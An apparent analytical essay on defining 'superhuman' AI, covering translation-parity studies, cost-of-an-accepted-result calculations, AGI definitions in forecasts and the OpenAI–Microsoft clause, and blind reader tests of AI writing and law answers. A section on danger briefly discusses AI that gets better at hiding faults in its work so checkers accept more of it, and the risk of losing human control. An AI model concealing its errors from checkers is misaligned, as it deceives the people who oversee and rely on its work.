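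Even the strictest standard, being better than every human, leaves open which humans count. The post gives the example of one brilliant radiologist who is still slightly better than the AI, and raises the question of whether the AI becomes superhuman when that radiologist retires or dies. Tasks such as persuasion have to be specified more closely, because an AI might be better than anyone at getting people to give $5 but worse than most at getting them to join a monastery. It also matters whether the AI can research its audience first and whether the audience knows it is an AI.

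A sensible answer is to choose the comparison group by purpose. Another commenter on Cotra's proposal suggested comparing medical advice with an average family doctor's, because that is the person most people would otherwise ask. A stranger on the internet is too low a standard, and hardly any patient has access to the world's leading physician. Choosing the group this way gives a definite and useful comparison, but it gives up on "superhuman" in the strict sense. The standard also varies by user, since a student who wants help with an essay might otherwise ask a friend, while a company might hire an agency.

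### Human parity in translation

Machine translation researchers have argued over claims of this kind since 2018, when Hassan, Aue and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. They defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between judges' scores for the system's translations and their scores for human translations of the same test set. The judges were bilingual crowd workers who used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately each translated sentence conveyed the meaning of the Chinese.

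Hassan and colleagues added that parity didn't mean the system was better than people or free of errors, and that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text. The comparison group also mattered, because the system that reached parity with professionals was significantly better than non-professional crowd workers. Parity of this sort is also a weaker finding than it sounds, because a crude enough test will fail to find a difference between almost any two things.

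Five months later, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators with nearly 14 years' experience on average to compare human and machine translations from the same data. The translators saw both versions together and chose the better one or declared a tie. They judged some of the material as single sentences in random order and some as whole articles.

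| Question | Choices for the human version, single sentences | Choices for the human version, whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Which conveys the meaning better? | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Which is better English? | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

The figures leave out ties. When the translators judged the meaning of single sentences, their preferences were close enough to evenly split to agree with Microsoft's result. In the other three cases they significantly preferred the human version, partly because the system translated each sentence separately. In a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A judge who saw only one of those sentences could not have noticed the inconsistency.

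The professionals preferred the human English even when judging one sentence at a time, so the use of whole articles doesn't fully explain the changed result. The study was also small, with only a few judges for each question, and they often disagreed. In effect, the two teams defined the task differently, with the Microsoft team treating it as translating sentences and Läubli and colleagues as translating whole articles. Läubli and colleagues didn't accuse the Microsoft team of a mistake. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) later offered advice on how to test claims of human parity.

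Systems can now translate whole documents, and they are often rated above human translators. According to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, which covers the yearly contest held by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the human translation reached the top group in only six of the fifteen language pairs that included a human translation. It came first from English into Japanese but between 11th and 13th from English into Chinese. The best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model. The judges were mostly professional translators, and they saw each passage in the context of its document, so the 2018 objection no longer applies.

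Other objections to calling these systems superhuman translators are stronger. Professionals produced the human translations, but without the checking that a sworn statement or a published novel would get, so the systems were not compared with the best human work. Literary texts got the highest scores, which surprised the organisers. However, the English sample was an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and judges who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that contains none but has lost the author's voice. From English into Maasai, Gemini took first place ahead of the human translator, but few people would call that superhuman translation, because the scores were 9.8 and 9.6 out of 100. Either both translations were nearly useless or something had gone wrong with the judging, and the four judges for that language pair did agree with one another unusually little.

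Different judges can reverse a result. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) gave 13 professional linguists English–Russian translations from the 2024 contest, with no time pressure. The linguists typically spent more than six minutes on each version of a passage, compared with 34 seconds in the original contest, and marked about seven times as many errors. In the original judging of these passages, the human translation came third on overall score and first on a weighted count of errors. When the linguists judged it, it came first on overall score, by less than a tenth of a point, and third on weighted errors. Popov and colleagues concluded that the best systems may have passed human translators in accuracy but still trail them in fluency. The professionals of 2018 had also favoured the human versions more strongly for their English than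 for their accuracy.

Test design has improved since Declerck and colleagues criticised the language tests of 2023 and recommended refreshing them, mixing hard items with easy ones, and using human judges alongside automatic scores. The translation contest now uses new texts each year, picks difficult ones where it can and employs human judges. Zouhar and colleagues attach a written rule to each of their hard examples, such as not using *sestra* for the two nurses. A model that could not have translated the sentence correctly can still check another translation against the rule. But a person first has to find the mistake and write the rule, and Declerck and colleagues had warned that deliberately difficult examples can give rare problems too much weight. A system could fail most of the collection and still translate ordinary letters better than a professional.

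Human translations to compare systems against are also getting harder to find. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) says that any reference translations will be machine output that people have edited or that software has selected and reviewed. Such references can help rank systems against one another but offer little evidence about whether the systems surpass people working alone.

### Whether the claim is meaningless or incomplete

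Barack and Jaegle are the strictest critics of comparisons of this kind. They argue that because ability depends on surroundings, comparing the intelligence of different agents is ill-posed and AGI in the strict sense is impossible. They imagine Fred, a master toolmaker of the Stone Age, and George, who pushes buttons in the year 3000 while machines make far better tools than Fred's. It's hard to say which of them is more intelligent, because each depends on the world he grew up in, but George's tools are clearly better. Barack and Jaegle accept comparisons of performance once someone has fixed a measure, and a claim that an AI is superhuman at a task requires only a comparison of performance. Someone still has to decide which tools each side may use, such as whether Fred may use the machines.

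Aguilera Briones concludes, more mildly, that the AGI claim isn't false but that nobody can settle it publicly until the claimant supplies what is missing. Claims of superhuman writing or coding also seem incomplete rather than meaningless. Once somebody fills in the gaps, evidence can support or refute them. For example, a completed claim might be that an AI outscores every sixteen-year-old candidate on 500-word history answers marked by a particular exam board.

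The more exactly someone specifies a writing task, the less the result implies about writing in general, and many people who hear "superhuman at writing" will think of novels and newspaper columns. The unrestricted claim, that an AI writes better essays than every human on every subject, is also clear enough once there is an agreed way to judge the essays. But if the containment argument is even roughly correct, no AI with only narrow abilities could satisfy it. "Superhuman in a narrow domain" can therefore be true of exam answers, but it poorly describes any AI that is superhuman at essay writing as a whole.

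Even when the brief, the writers and the time limit are fully specified, readers may prefer different essays. A majority vote would produce a winner, but someone who thinks the majority has poor taste would have no reason to accept the result. This is less of a problem for programs, as long as the goal is to pass a set of tests. For essays, the disagreement may matter less in practice than in theory, because whoever commissions an essay chooses the brief, judges the result and knows who else could have written it.

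## The view that commercial competitiveness is the better measure

A firm can decide whether to use an AI for writing without settling whether the AI is superhuman at it. Suppose an online shop needs a thousand product descriptions. The manager knows what they are for, who would otherwise write them, what that person charges and how much harm a mistake would do. If the AI's descriptions are good enough and cost less than the writer's, even including the cost of checking them, the manager will use the AI. Supporters of the commercial view think this choice compares the AI with people more usefully than any ranking of writers does.

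A purchase therefore determines which tasks the AI must do, whom it is compared with and who judges the results, which a claim of superhuman performance tends to leave open. The shop's budget limits how many drafts the AI may produce, and the cost of a bad description determines how reliable the AI has to be. Nobody has to decide whether product descriptions count as a separate domain, and an AI company gains nothing by defining the domain differently, because the shop still needs the same descriptions.

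Two buyers can also disagree without either being wrong. A literary magazine might turn down the AI that the shop uses, because its readers expect better prose and it knows writers who can supply it. The two decisions are compatible as choices about what to buy, though they would conflict if each were a verdict on whether the AI writes better than people.

An AI can be superhuman at a task and still not be worth buying. OpenAI's o3 outscored the average online worker on the ARC-AGI puzzles at hundreds of times the price, so nobody who just wanted the puzzles solved would have chosen it. An AI that writes worse than most copywriters, however, could take much of their work if it cost a few cents a page. Anyone looking for superhuman systems would miss that AI, but people worried about copywriters' jobs need to know about it.

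The commercial test relies on buyers recognising good work. Someone who orders a legal letter may not discover its flaws until the case reaches court, and a student who buys an essay probably wants a good mark more than a good essay. So a sale shows only that the buyer expected the work to serve some purpose.

### The cost of an accepted result

The simplest commercial threshold is cost parity on a single task, when an acceptable result costs the same from an AI as from a person, including checking and repair. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol et al., 2025) proposes calculating the cost of a correct answer by dividing the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. For example, an AI that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per correct answer on average.

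They compared this with the cost of a human expert. For each set of test problems, they estimated what qualifications a person would need, how long a typical problem would take and what such people earn. They used pay and working times reported by the test's creators where available, and otherwise relied on evidence such as the time limits in mathematics contests and the rates private tutors charge.

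This calculation leaves out the cost of checking whether an answer is correct. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) adds that cost, plus the cost of having a person do the job after giving up on the AI. It assumes that a human answer costs $1 and each check costs 10 cents. Checking often costs far more than a tenth as much as the work itself.

If an attempt costs G, checking it costs V, and the buyer accepts a share S of the results, then each accepted result costs (G + V)/S on average. In the invented cases below, having a person do the job costs $60, including any checking of their work.

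| Case | Attempt | Check | Share accepted | Cost per accepted result | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, ordinary checker | $2 | $15 | 60% | $28 | AI |
| Weak AI, ordinary checker | $2 | $15 | 25% | $68 | Person |
| Good AI, expert checker | $2 | $40 | 60% | $70 | Person |

The weak AI loses because it fails too often. The good AI is equally capable whoever checks its work, but it wins when the checker is ordinary, such as a shop assistant looking over descriptions of garden chairs, and loses when the checker is an expert, such as a pharmacist who has to read every description of a medicine. Even if the good AI were free, each accepted result would cost $67 with the expert checking, so a cut in the price of AI would not be enough to make the pharmacy choose it.

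The AI is cheaper whenever G + V is less than S times the price of a person. That requires an acceptance rate above 28% with the ordinary checker and above 70% with the expert. Just below either threshold, a small improvement in the AI reverses the decision. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes similar sudden switches in a mathematical model where a worker decides whether to give a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. A worker who catches an error has to redo the task. Without AI, only the worker's own efficiency matters in this model, but once AI is available, the effort of checking matters too.

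So far the buyer has kept running the AI until it produced something acceptable. That works if the attempts are independent, but an AI may fail at the same 40% of jobs however often it tries. A more cautious buyer would run it once and send any failures to a person. The good AI with the ordinary checker would then cost 17 + 0.4 × 60, or $41 a job. The weak AI would cost $62 and the good AI with the expert checker $66, so the decisions would stay the same.

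If a person could repair a failed result for $20, the average cost would fall to $25 for the good AI with the ordinary checker, $32 for the weak AI and $50 for the good AI with the expert, all below the $60 a person charges to do the whole job. The buyer would then be using the AI together with some of a person's time. Whether that counts as choosing the AI over a person is partly a matter of definition, but the person who used to do every job would earn less.

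*EULER* (2026) estimates the cost of a verified mathematical result from a system of AI agents and from a simpler AI search. It doesn't show whether either is cheaper than a mathematician. With human experts' time valued at $200 an hour, a result from the full system cost an estimated 12% more. The difference was 3% at $100 an hour and 21% at $400. The estimates are uncertain, and at $200 the full system could have been anywhere from 9% cheaper to 36% more expensive. Still, the cost comparison changed with the experts' hourly rate, even though the systems and their results stayed the same.

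The calculation also leaves out 552 hours of development work, which would have cost about $110,000 at $200 an hour. That adds about a dollar per job for a buyer with a hundred thousand jobs, but $1,100 per job for a buyer with a hundred. Cost parity can therefore depend on how much work of the same kind a buyer has.

### From one task to most of the economy

Some commercial thresholds cover much more than a single task. A "drop-in remote worker" is an AI that an employer could hire much as it would a remote human contractor, with similar instructions and supervision. The AI would have to do the whole job, which includes remembering last month's decisions, noticing when a request makes no sense and working out what to do next, as well as writing the reports.

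This threshold can also be too demanding, because employers design jobs for people. A dishwashing machine isn't a drop-in replacement for a person at the sink, since it can't pick up a plate, but restaurants that buy one employ fewer people to wash up. Similarly, an AI could provide most of what a company needs from a department without being able to fill any single job in it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a more exact threshold for AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines such an AI as one that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if it appeared today and had three months to prepare with a large technology company's resources. It wouldn't have to do all those jobs at once, but it would have to be able to do any tenth of them using no more than half of the country's computing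 power for AI, which works as a rough price limit.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economic value determines which tasks count, but the definition sets no limit on the system's price. An AI that did most jobs better than people at a hundred times their wages would meet it, though few employers would use it. The charter also doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform. Morris and colleagues think the definition best matches "Exceptional", the level just below superhuman in their matrix.

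Morris and colleagues like the charter's focus on what a system can do rather than how it works, and they see economic value as a possible measure. But they think this measure may miss part of intelligence. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence have no well-defined economic value, although creativity can sell books and emotional intelligence may help someone run a company.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft needed a more definite test for AGI, because Microsoft stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from 2019 onwards. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion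 in total. According to The Decoder, this condition was in addition to the charter's requirement to outperform people at most valuable work. OpenAI was then losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

The $100 billion figure came from what OpenAI had promised its investors, so it made sense as protection for them but was a poor measure of ability. Profit depends on competition as well as on how good the product is. If three companies had equally brilliant systems and undercut one another, none might earn $100 billion, while a company with a mediocre system and no rivals could do very well. The phrase "able to generate" also apparently allowed a system to qualify before it had earned the money, so someone would have had to predict its profits.

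In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement of AGI. They dropped the arrangement six months later. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* states that its payments to Microsoft will continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times (*OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, 2026) that Microsoft had given up exclusive rights in return for certainty and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the AGI clause. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 also put less emphasis on AGI than its charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

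Mustafa Suleyman proposed another economic test, in which an AI gets $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. This measures one system's success in business, but a system might pass by finding a single good trade. METR's *AGI*, an overview from an organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions growth of 10% a year in world output as another economic definition. That depends on the whole world economy, which could take years to respond to an extremely capable system.

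### The superhuman coder

A definition of "superhuman" can also include speed and cost. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* predicted when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", as part of the forecasting for *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does. With 5% of its computing budget, the company must also be able to run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers, and each copy must finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

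A company with 100 research engineers would therefore have 3,000 copies of the AI, which together could do the work of 90,000 engineers as good as its best. This test is weaker than the strict sense of superhuman in one respect, because the AI only has to match the best engineer's work, but it is much more demanding about speed and cost. An AI that wrote better code than anyone alive but used half the company's computers would fail.

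The definition also limits the task fairly tightly. For example, the coder has to carry out experiments but doesn't have to think of them or decide which are worth running. Lifland and Jurkovic expected most such systems to have reasonable judgement about research anyway, but they didn't require it.

In one of their methods, Lifland and Jurkovic treated improvements in speed and cost as a separate step. They imagined an AI that could already do the exact projects that AI companies pursue, at the cost and speed of a person, and estimated how long it would take to become cheap and fast enough to count as superhuman. At the rate of progress in 2024, Lifland's median estimate was 6.9 months and Jurkovic's was 6. Both thought it might take only a month or as long as several years. On this account, superhuman coding could differ from human-level coding only in cost and speed.

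The AI Futures Project later moved to the Automated Coder, a milestone with a weaker efficiency requirement. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this milestone as the point at which a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This makes a buyer's choice part of the definition. The AI doesn't have to be better than people at every part of the job, because a very large number of cheap copies could make up for some weaknesses.

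Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, similarly define a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as an AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the best researchers in the world and no AI. In November 2026 they forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

Both definitions compare an all-AI staff with one that has no AI. Real companies use both people and AI, and a company that would refuse to give up its AI might still want to keep its engineers. The all-or-nothing choice is artificial, but it avoids the question of who deserves credit when a person repairs an AI's work.

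The same reasoning can apply to a model's time horizon, which is usually defined as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Futures Project suggests that a more natural definition for coding would be the task length beyond which a buyer does better to hire a person. Under that definition, a model that beat people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

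### Ability that nobody buys

Morris and colleagues object to any definition of AGI that requires the system to be in use. They want a system to count as AGI once it has shown that it can perform the required tasks, because law, ethics or custom may prevent people from using a capable system. For example, if a country forbids AI to prescribe drugs, AI will write no prescriptions there, however good the systems are.

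This objection is strong against counting sales or lost jobs, but weaker against asking whether a buyer *would* choose the AI. Morris and colleagues themselves accept being "capable of substituting for labor" as a measure of potential. Cost parity can also be treated as a measure of potential, tested under realistic conditions and at realistic prices. But sales figures can't then show whether an AI meets the standard, so someone has to design the test and decide which obstacles to leave out.

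That decision is hard because the same cost can have different causes. The pharmacy in the invented example pays $40 for an expert to check each description. If the expert finds dangerous mistakes, the $40 reflects a weakness in the AI and belongs in the calculation. If the expert never finds any and is there only because the law requires a signature, the AI is good enough and the rule makes it expensive. The difference doesn't matter to a buyer, who pays either way, but it matters to anyone judging the AI's ability.

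Habit can also keep people from using AI where the law allows it, so how much they delegate to it is a poor guide to what it can do. Gwern's *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard* (2024) suggests that people who can't find a use for AI ask whether they could hand the task to a human who worked for free. If explaining the task and fixing the result would take longer than doing it themselves, they wouldn't want the human's help either, and the difficulty has little to do with AI.

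Gwern gives the example of a short essay on why cats suddenly bite people who are stroking them. Gwern valued it at about $100 and thought feedback from several language models had contributed less than 5% of that. The models wrote in the wrong style, had no access to the anecdotes in Gwern's notes and couldn't insert the text in the right place on the website. But Gwern thought even the models of 2024 could probably have written the essay if they had been trained on Gwern's earlier writing and given the notes and the right software. Gwern would have paid $100 an essay for perhaps ten essays a month with such a setup, but was actually spending about $50 a month on AI.

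Gwern thought that without a well-designed workflow, a model would have to be superhuman to be worth much. It would have to be so eloquent and know so much about cats that its unedited essay was better than Gwern's. With such a workflow, a weaker model could have the same commercial value as a far stronger one in a browser window. Some of the practical obstacles have shrunk since 2024 because AI agents can now search and edit collections of files, but somebody still has to organise the notes.

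A supporter of the commercial test can accept all this. Reorganising an office costs money, and a buyer is right to count it. If the AI isn't worth buying after that, the test is correct for that buyer. But it would be a mistake to infer from a lack of buyers that the AI can't do the work. The mistake could be serious, because once somebody has built the right workflow, many buyers may find the AI worth buying at about the same time. Gwern expects some people to find AI useless right until it can replace them.

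### When the price of work changes

Definitions that refer to "most economically valuable work" also have to specify when to measure its value. *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (2025), a series of LessWrong posts by an engineer, gives an example from farming. More than half of people in England once worked in agriculture. Machines now do most of that work, but it would be odd to claim that farm machines outperform people at most economically valuable work, because farming is a small part of today's economy.

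Suppose an economy produces $100 worth of goods, half of it food, and machines then cut the cost of food by 90%. If people eat the same amount as before, they spend $5 on it. If the former farm workers produce $45 worth of other things, the total is $100 again. The work that machines took over was worth half of the total at the old prices, but is worth only a twentieth at the new ones. The share doesn't always shrink like this, because people sometimes buy far more of something when its price falls.

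ParrotRobot prefers to measure value after the economy has adjusted. AI would then meet OpenAI's definition only if it could do more than half of the valuable work that remained, and it would earn more than half of national income. This would give people who try to predict AGI from sales a threshold to use. The AI Futures Project calculated in December 2025 that the leading AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031 if the trend continued. The group gave this method some weight but said it was unclear how much revenue would indicate AGI.

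Another LessWrong user, robo, disagreed and would use prices from before the change. Robo imagined someone in 1800 asking the people of 2025 how much of their economy was mechanised farming and how much was top hats. Both answers would be tiny, and the person would wrongly conclude that neither invention would matter much. Robo also worried about a future in which AI did all remote work for almost nothing while people still earned good wages from manual work. AI's share of the economy might then be small, even though it had transformed office life.

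ParrotRobot replied that people in that future wouldn't say they had AGI, since AI still couldn't do most of what they spent their days doing. If old prices were the standard, fifty years of ordinary software might gradually automate half of today's tasks and qualify as AGI without anyone noticing a major event.

Valuing work at old prices measures how much of present work AI could take over, while valuing it at new prices measures how much of the later economy would depend on AI. Old prices seem more practical for a forecast because the list of jobs already exists. The AI Futures Project takes this approach when it asks whether an AI that appeared today could do 95% of remote jobs.

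The problem also affects single tasks. If customers stop advertising the jobs that a chatbot can do, a test based on current advertisements will keep showing that AI can't do most of the advertised work. Human prices can also change. Suppose writers who used to charge $60 start using the AI themselves and cut their price to $25. The AI in the invented example costs $28 with an ordinary checker, so the buyer goes back to a writer even though the AI is as good as before. Anyone claiming cost parity therefore has to give a date and specify whether the person may use AI too.

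### When the question is danger

Human-level performance and price can both be the wrong measure of how dangerous an AI is. METR's overview warns that severe risks could also arise, to a lesser degree, from systems that fall short of AGI, including help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks and the loss of human control over AI. A system could contribute to any of these risks even if it would perform poorly as an employee.

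An accepted result can cost a criminal much less than it costs an employer. Suppose each attempt to break into a company's computers costs $2 and succeeds one time in a hundred. Few employers would use an AI that fails 99% of the time, and if they paid $15 to check each attempt, each success would cost them $1,700 on average. But the attacker finds out at once whether an attempt has worked and doesn't mind the failures, so a successful break-in costs $200 on average. A group trying to build a biological weapon might be willing to pay even a high price.

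A better approach is to list the abilities that could cause serious harm and set a threshold for each. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar do something like this in their bill, part of which would ban systems with any one of six dangerous traits. The thresholds still need care, because an ability may do little harm on its own. METR cites tests from 2024 in which assessors preferred an AI model's instructions for making chemical and biological weapons to those of experts 72% of the time, but someone would still have to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. METR also notes that reaching an audience for political propaganda may be harder than producing it.

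The commercial test works particularly badly for deception. If an AI gets better at hiding the faults in its work, checkers will accept more of that work, the cost of each accepted result will fall, and the buyer will think the AI has improved. Morris and colleagues had a related worry about Suleyman's test, that an AI aiming only at profit may pursue it in ways nobody wants.

Price matters when the danger depends on scale. One AI that can do the work of a good AI researcher is much less alarming than a hundred thousand copies of it, and the number of copies a company can run depends on what each one costs. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore included speed and cost in their definition of a superhuman coder, which they expected to accelerate AI progress. In AI research, the point at which a company would prefer AI to human researchers may also be very dangerous. Lifland and colleagues think companies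 are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe before they have one, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

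## Does AI write better than people?

In blind tests from 2025 and 2026, readers often preferred short pieces of AI writing to pieces by trained people. The AI's lead was sometimes large, but it could disappear when different readers judged the same texts. The tests also assigned the subject, seldom included the best writers in a field and mostly used pieces of a few hundred words.

### Trained readers and general readers

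*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI with 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) all had to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Each brief contained 20 extracts from the author's books, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. The writers earned $75 a passage and had no time limit.

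Readers then chose between one human passage and one AI passage without knowing which was which. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Half of the 10,920 choices were about which passage was better written, and half about which came closer to the author's style.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen material. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages that the writers had to imitate.

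| AI | Readers | Odds ratio, style | Odds ratio, quality | AI's share of choices on quality | Agreement on quality (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Trained | 0.16 | 0.13 | about 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompt only | General | 1.06 | 1.82 | about 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | Trained | 8.16 | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | General | 16.65 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI. The ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them, because each one divides the odds that readers chose the AI by the odds that they chose the person. If readers chose the AI in a share p of comparisons, the ratio is (p/(1 − p))². A ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers chose the AI about 74% of the time, not eight times out of nine. Kappa measures how much readers agreed, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

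When the AI had only a prompt, trained readers chose the human passage nearly three times in four, while general readers tended to prefer the AI's. Both groups read the same passages, so whether the AI wrote worse than trained writers depended on who was judging. Fine-tuning shifted both groups towards the AI and removed most of the signs that software uses to recognise AI text. Pangram, a detection program, identified 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers had disliked the most detectable passages, partly because those passages were full of clichés.

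Three trained readers judged each pair, and a kappa of 0.67 implies that all three made the same choice about three times in four. This agreement suggests that the 58% figure reflects a mix of pairs where they thought the fine-tuned AI was clearly better and pairs where they thought the person was, rather than a general view that the two were about equally good. A superhuman writer should not lose so often and so clearly to people who are still early in their careers.

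General readers hardly agreed with each other. After the models were fine-tuned, two general readers judging the same pair of passages would have agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 58% by chance. As a group they did prefer the AI, 70% of the time, but that is little help in predicting which passage any one of them would enjoy. Each fine-tuned model also wrote only one passage, so these results depend on 30 pieces of AI writing. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might please trained readers without fine-tuning.

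A much larger test produced a smaller margin. In March 2026, more than 86,000 readers took a New York Times quiz that compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI's, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. The readers had chosen to take a quiz about AI, so they may not be typical.

An informal classroom test suggests one reason why readers disagree about AI writing. In *My students compared my writing against ChatGPT*, Manzoor describes giving a writing class at University College London one of Manzoor's newspaper columns and a 700-word piece in which ChatGPT made the same argument in the same style. Most students preferred ChatGPT's piece and said it was better argued and more clearly structured. Many were international students who had never heard of Nigel Farage or Pulp's "Disco 2000", so the column's jokes and references meant little to them. The students who subscribed to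 newspapers liked the AI version least, and one of them called it "cold".

Manzoor suspects that the editor who commissioned the column would have sent the AI version back for more work. That seems plausible but untested. The students may also have been right about what would serve readers like themselves. A column that assumes its readers know British pop songs suits some audiences better than others. A mixed audience may prefer an AI version written for everybody, even if readers of the newspaper where the column appeared would prefer the original.

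AI judges may favour AI prose more than people do. In Future of Being Human's *Publish or Perish*, an academic named Maynard describes rewriting, line by line, a paper that Anthropic's Fable 5 had drafted from Maynard's earlier work. Fable 5, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all preferred the AI's draft to the rewrite, even though neither version carried a name. Fable 5 praised the draft's compressed sentences and the "mic drop" at the end of each paragraph, habits that Maynard had found tiring and tried to remove. This was a single paper, and Maynard was judging Maynard's own editing, but it is a reason to be careful with any study in which one AI marks another.

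### What readers believe about the author

Readers' opinions also depend on who they think wrote the text. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested this in *Bot or not*, published in Judgment and Decision Making in 2026. They gave 1,682 adults one short story each, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. People wrote three of the six stories and ChatGPT wrote the other three. Sears and Weisberg told some readers that a person had written their story and others that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true.

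Readers rated the AI stories higher than the human ones. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) put the difference at 6% for quality and 8% for how engaging the stories were. Readers also gave higher ratings when they believed the author was human, whether or not that was true. The highest ratings therefore went to AI stories labelled as human-written, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

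About 280 people read each story, so the study gives a good estimate of how much people liked those six stories. But three stories by ChatGPT and three by people are very small samples for judging either, especially human writers. Different stories might have reversed the 6% difference.

In two further experiments, Sears and Weisberg asked 905 adults to read one story of each kind and guess which was which, and they did no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. This fits poorly with the idea that experienced readers can always tell when AI wrote a text. But it doesn't contradict the trained readers' dislike of prompted AI, because a reader can find a passage hackneyed without suspecting that a machine wrote it.

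Readers who rate AI writing lower may still pay for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, showed 654 people the start of a story by ChatGPT, told them that either a person or an AI had written it, and measured how much money or work they would give to read the ending. Readers said they preferred the supposedly human story, but most gave the same time and money whichever label they saw (Johnson, 2025). The experiment used one story and small sums, so it can't show how people choose the books they buy, but it does show why surveys of attitudes to AI writing are a poor substitute for observing what readers do.

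The Commonwealth Short Story Prize may have tested AI fiction by accident. In 2026 readers online accused three of its five winning entries of being AI-generated, and a detection program also flagged them, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*. A separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive, so the stories can't count as evidence for either side. If AI did write them, it beat the other entrants in front of literary judges who didn't know they were comparing it with people, which would be better evidence than most of the experiments provide.

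### Answers to law students

Law, unlike fiction, has a profession that more or less sets the standard for good work, and AI's clearest victory over working professionals comes from a study of law teaching. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues (2026) recruited sixteen professors from fourteen American law schools who all taught contracts from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions like those students bring to office hours, and the researchers selected 40. Some were about a case or a rule, some about how the law would apply to invented facts, and some about what the law ought to be.

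Each professor wrote short answers to some of the questions. Two AI systems also answered them. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other was NotebookLM, a Google product that could look things up in the casebook. The professors then judged 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Eventually, the Steam Drill Always Wins* quotes the main results at length:

- The AI systems won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors, and the lead was similar for every type of question.
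- Gemini beat all but one of the professors, and its difference from that professor was too small to be statistically significant.
- NotebookLM beat fifteen professors and tied with the other.
- Judges flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful, meaning likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers.

Professors are presumably better than general readers at noticing a wrong answer in confident prose, and they largely agreed with one another. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, the researchers matched the AI's answers to the human ones in length and structure. They also measured features such as clarity and confidence of tone, which explained only part of the AI's lead. So the professors don't seem to have been choosing the longest or neatest answer.

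Judges flagged almost 40% of one professor's answers as harmful but only 1% of the most careful professor's, a lower rate than either AI's. A law school has good reason to prefer an AI to a randomly chosen professor, but it might not if it could send every student to its most careful one.

A 75% win rate is also a modest lead by chess standards, equivalent to about 190 Elo points. Stockfish's lead over the highest human rating ever recorded is more than four times as large, and its lead over the average professional is larger still.

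The short written answer is only part of what happens in office hours, where a professor can also find out what has confused the student and ask a question back. Nyarko said the study measured the quality of answers, and that how to use AI to help students learn more was still an open question.

### Reviews of research papers

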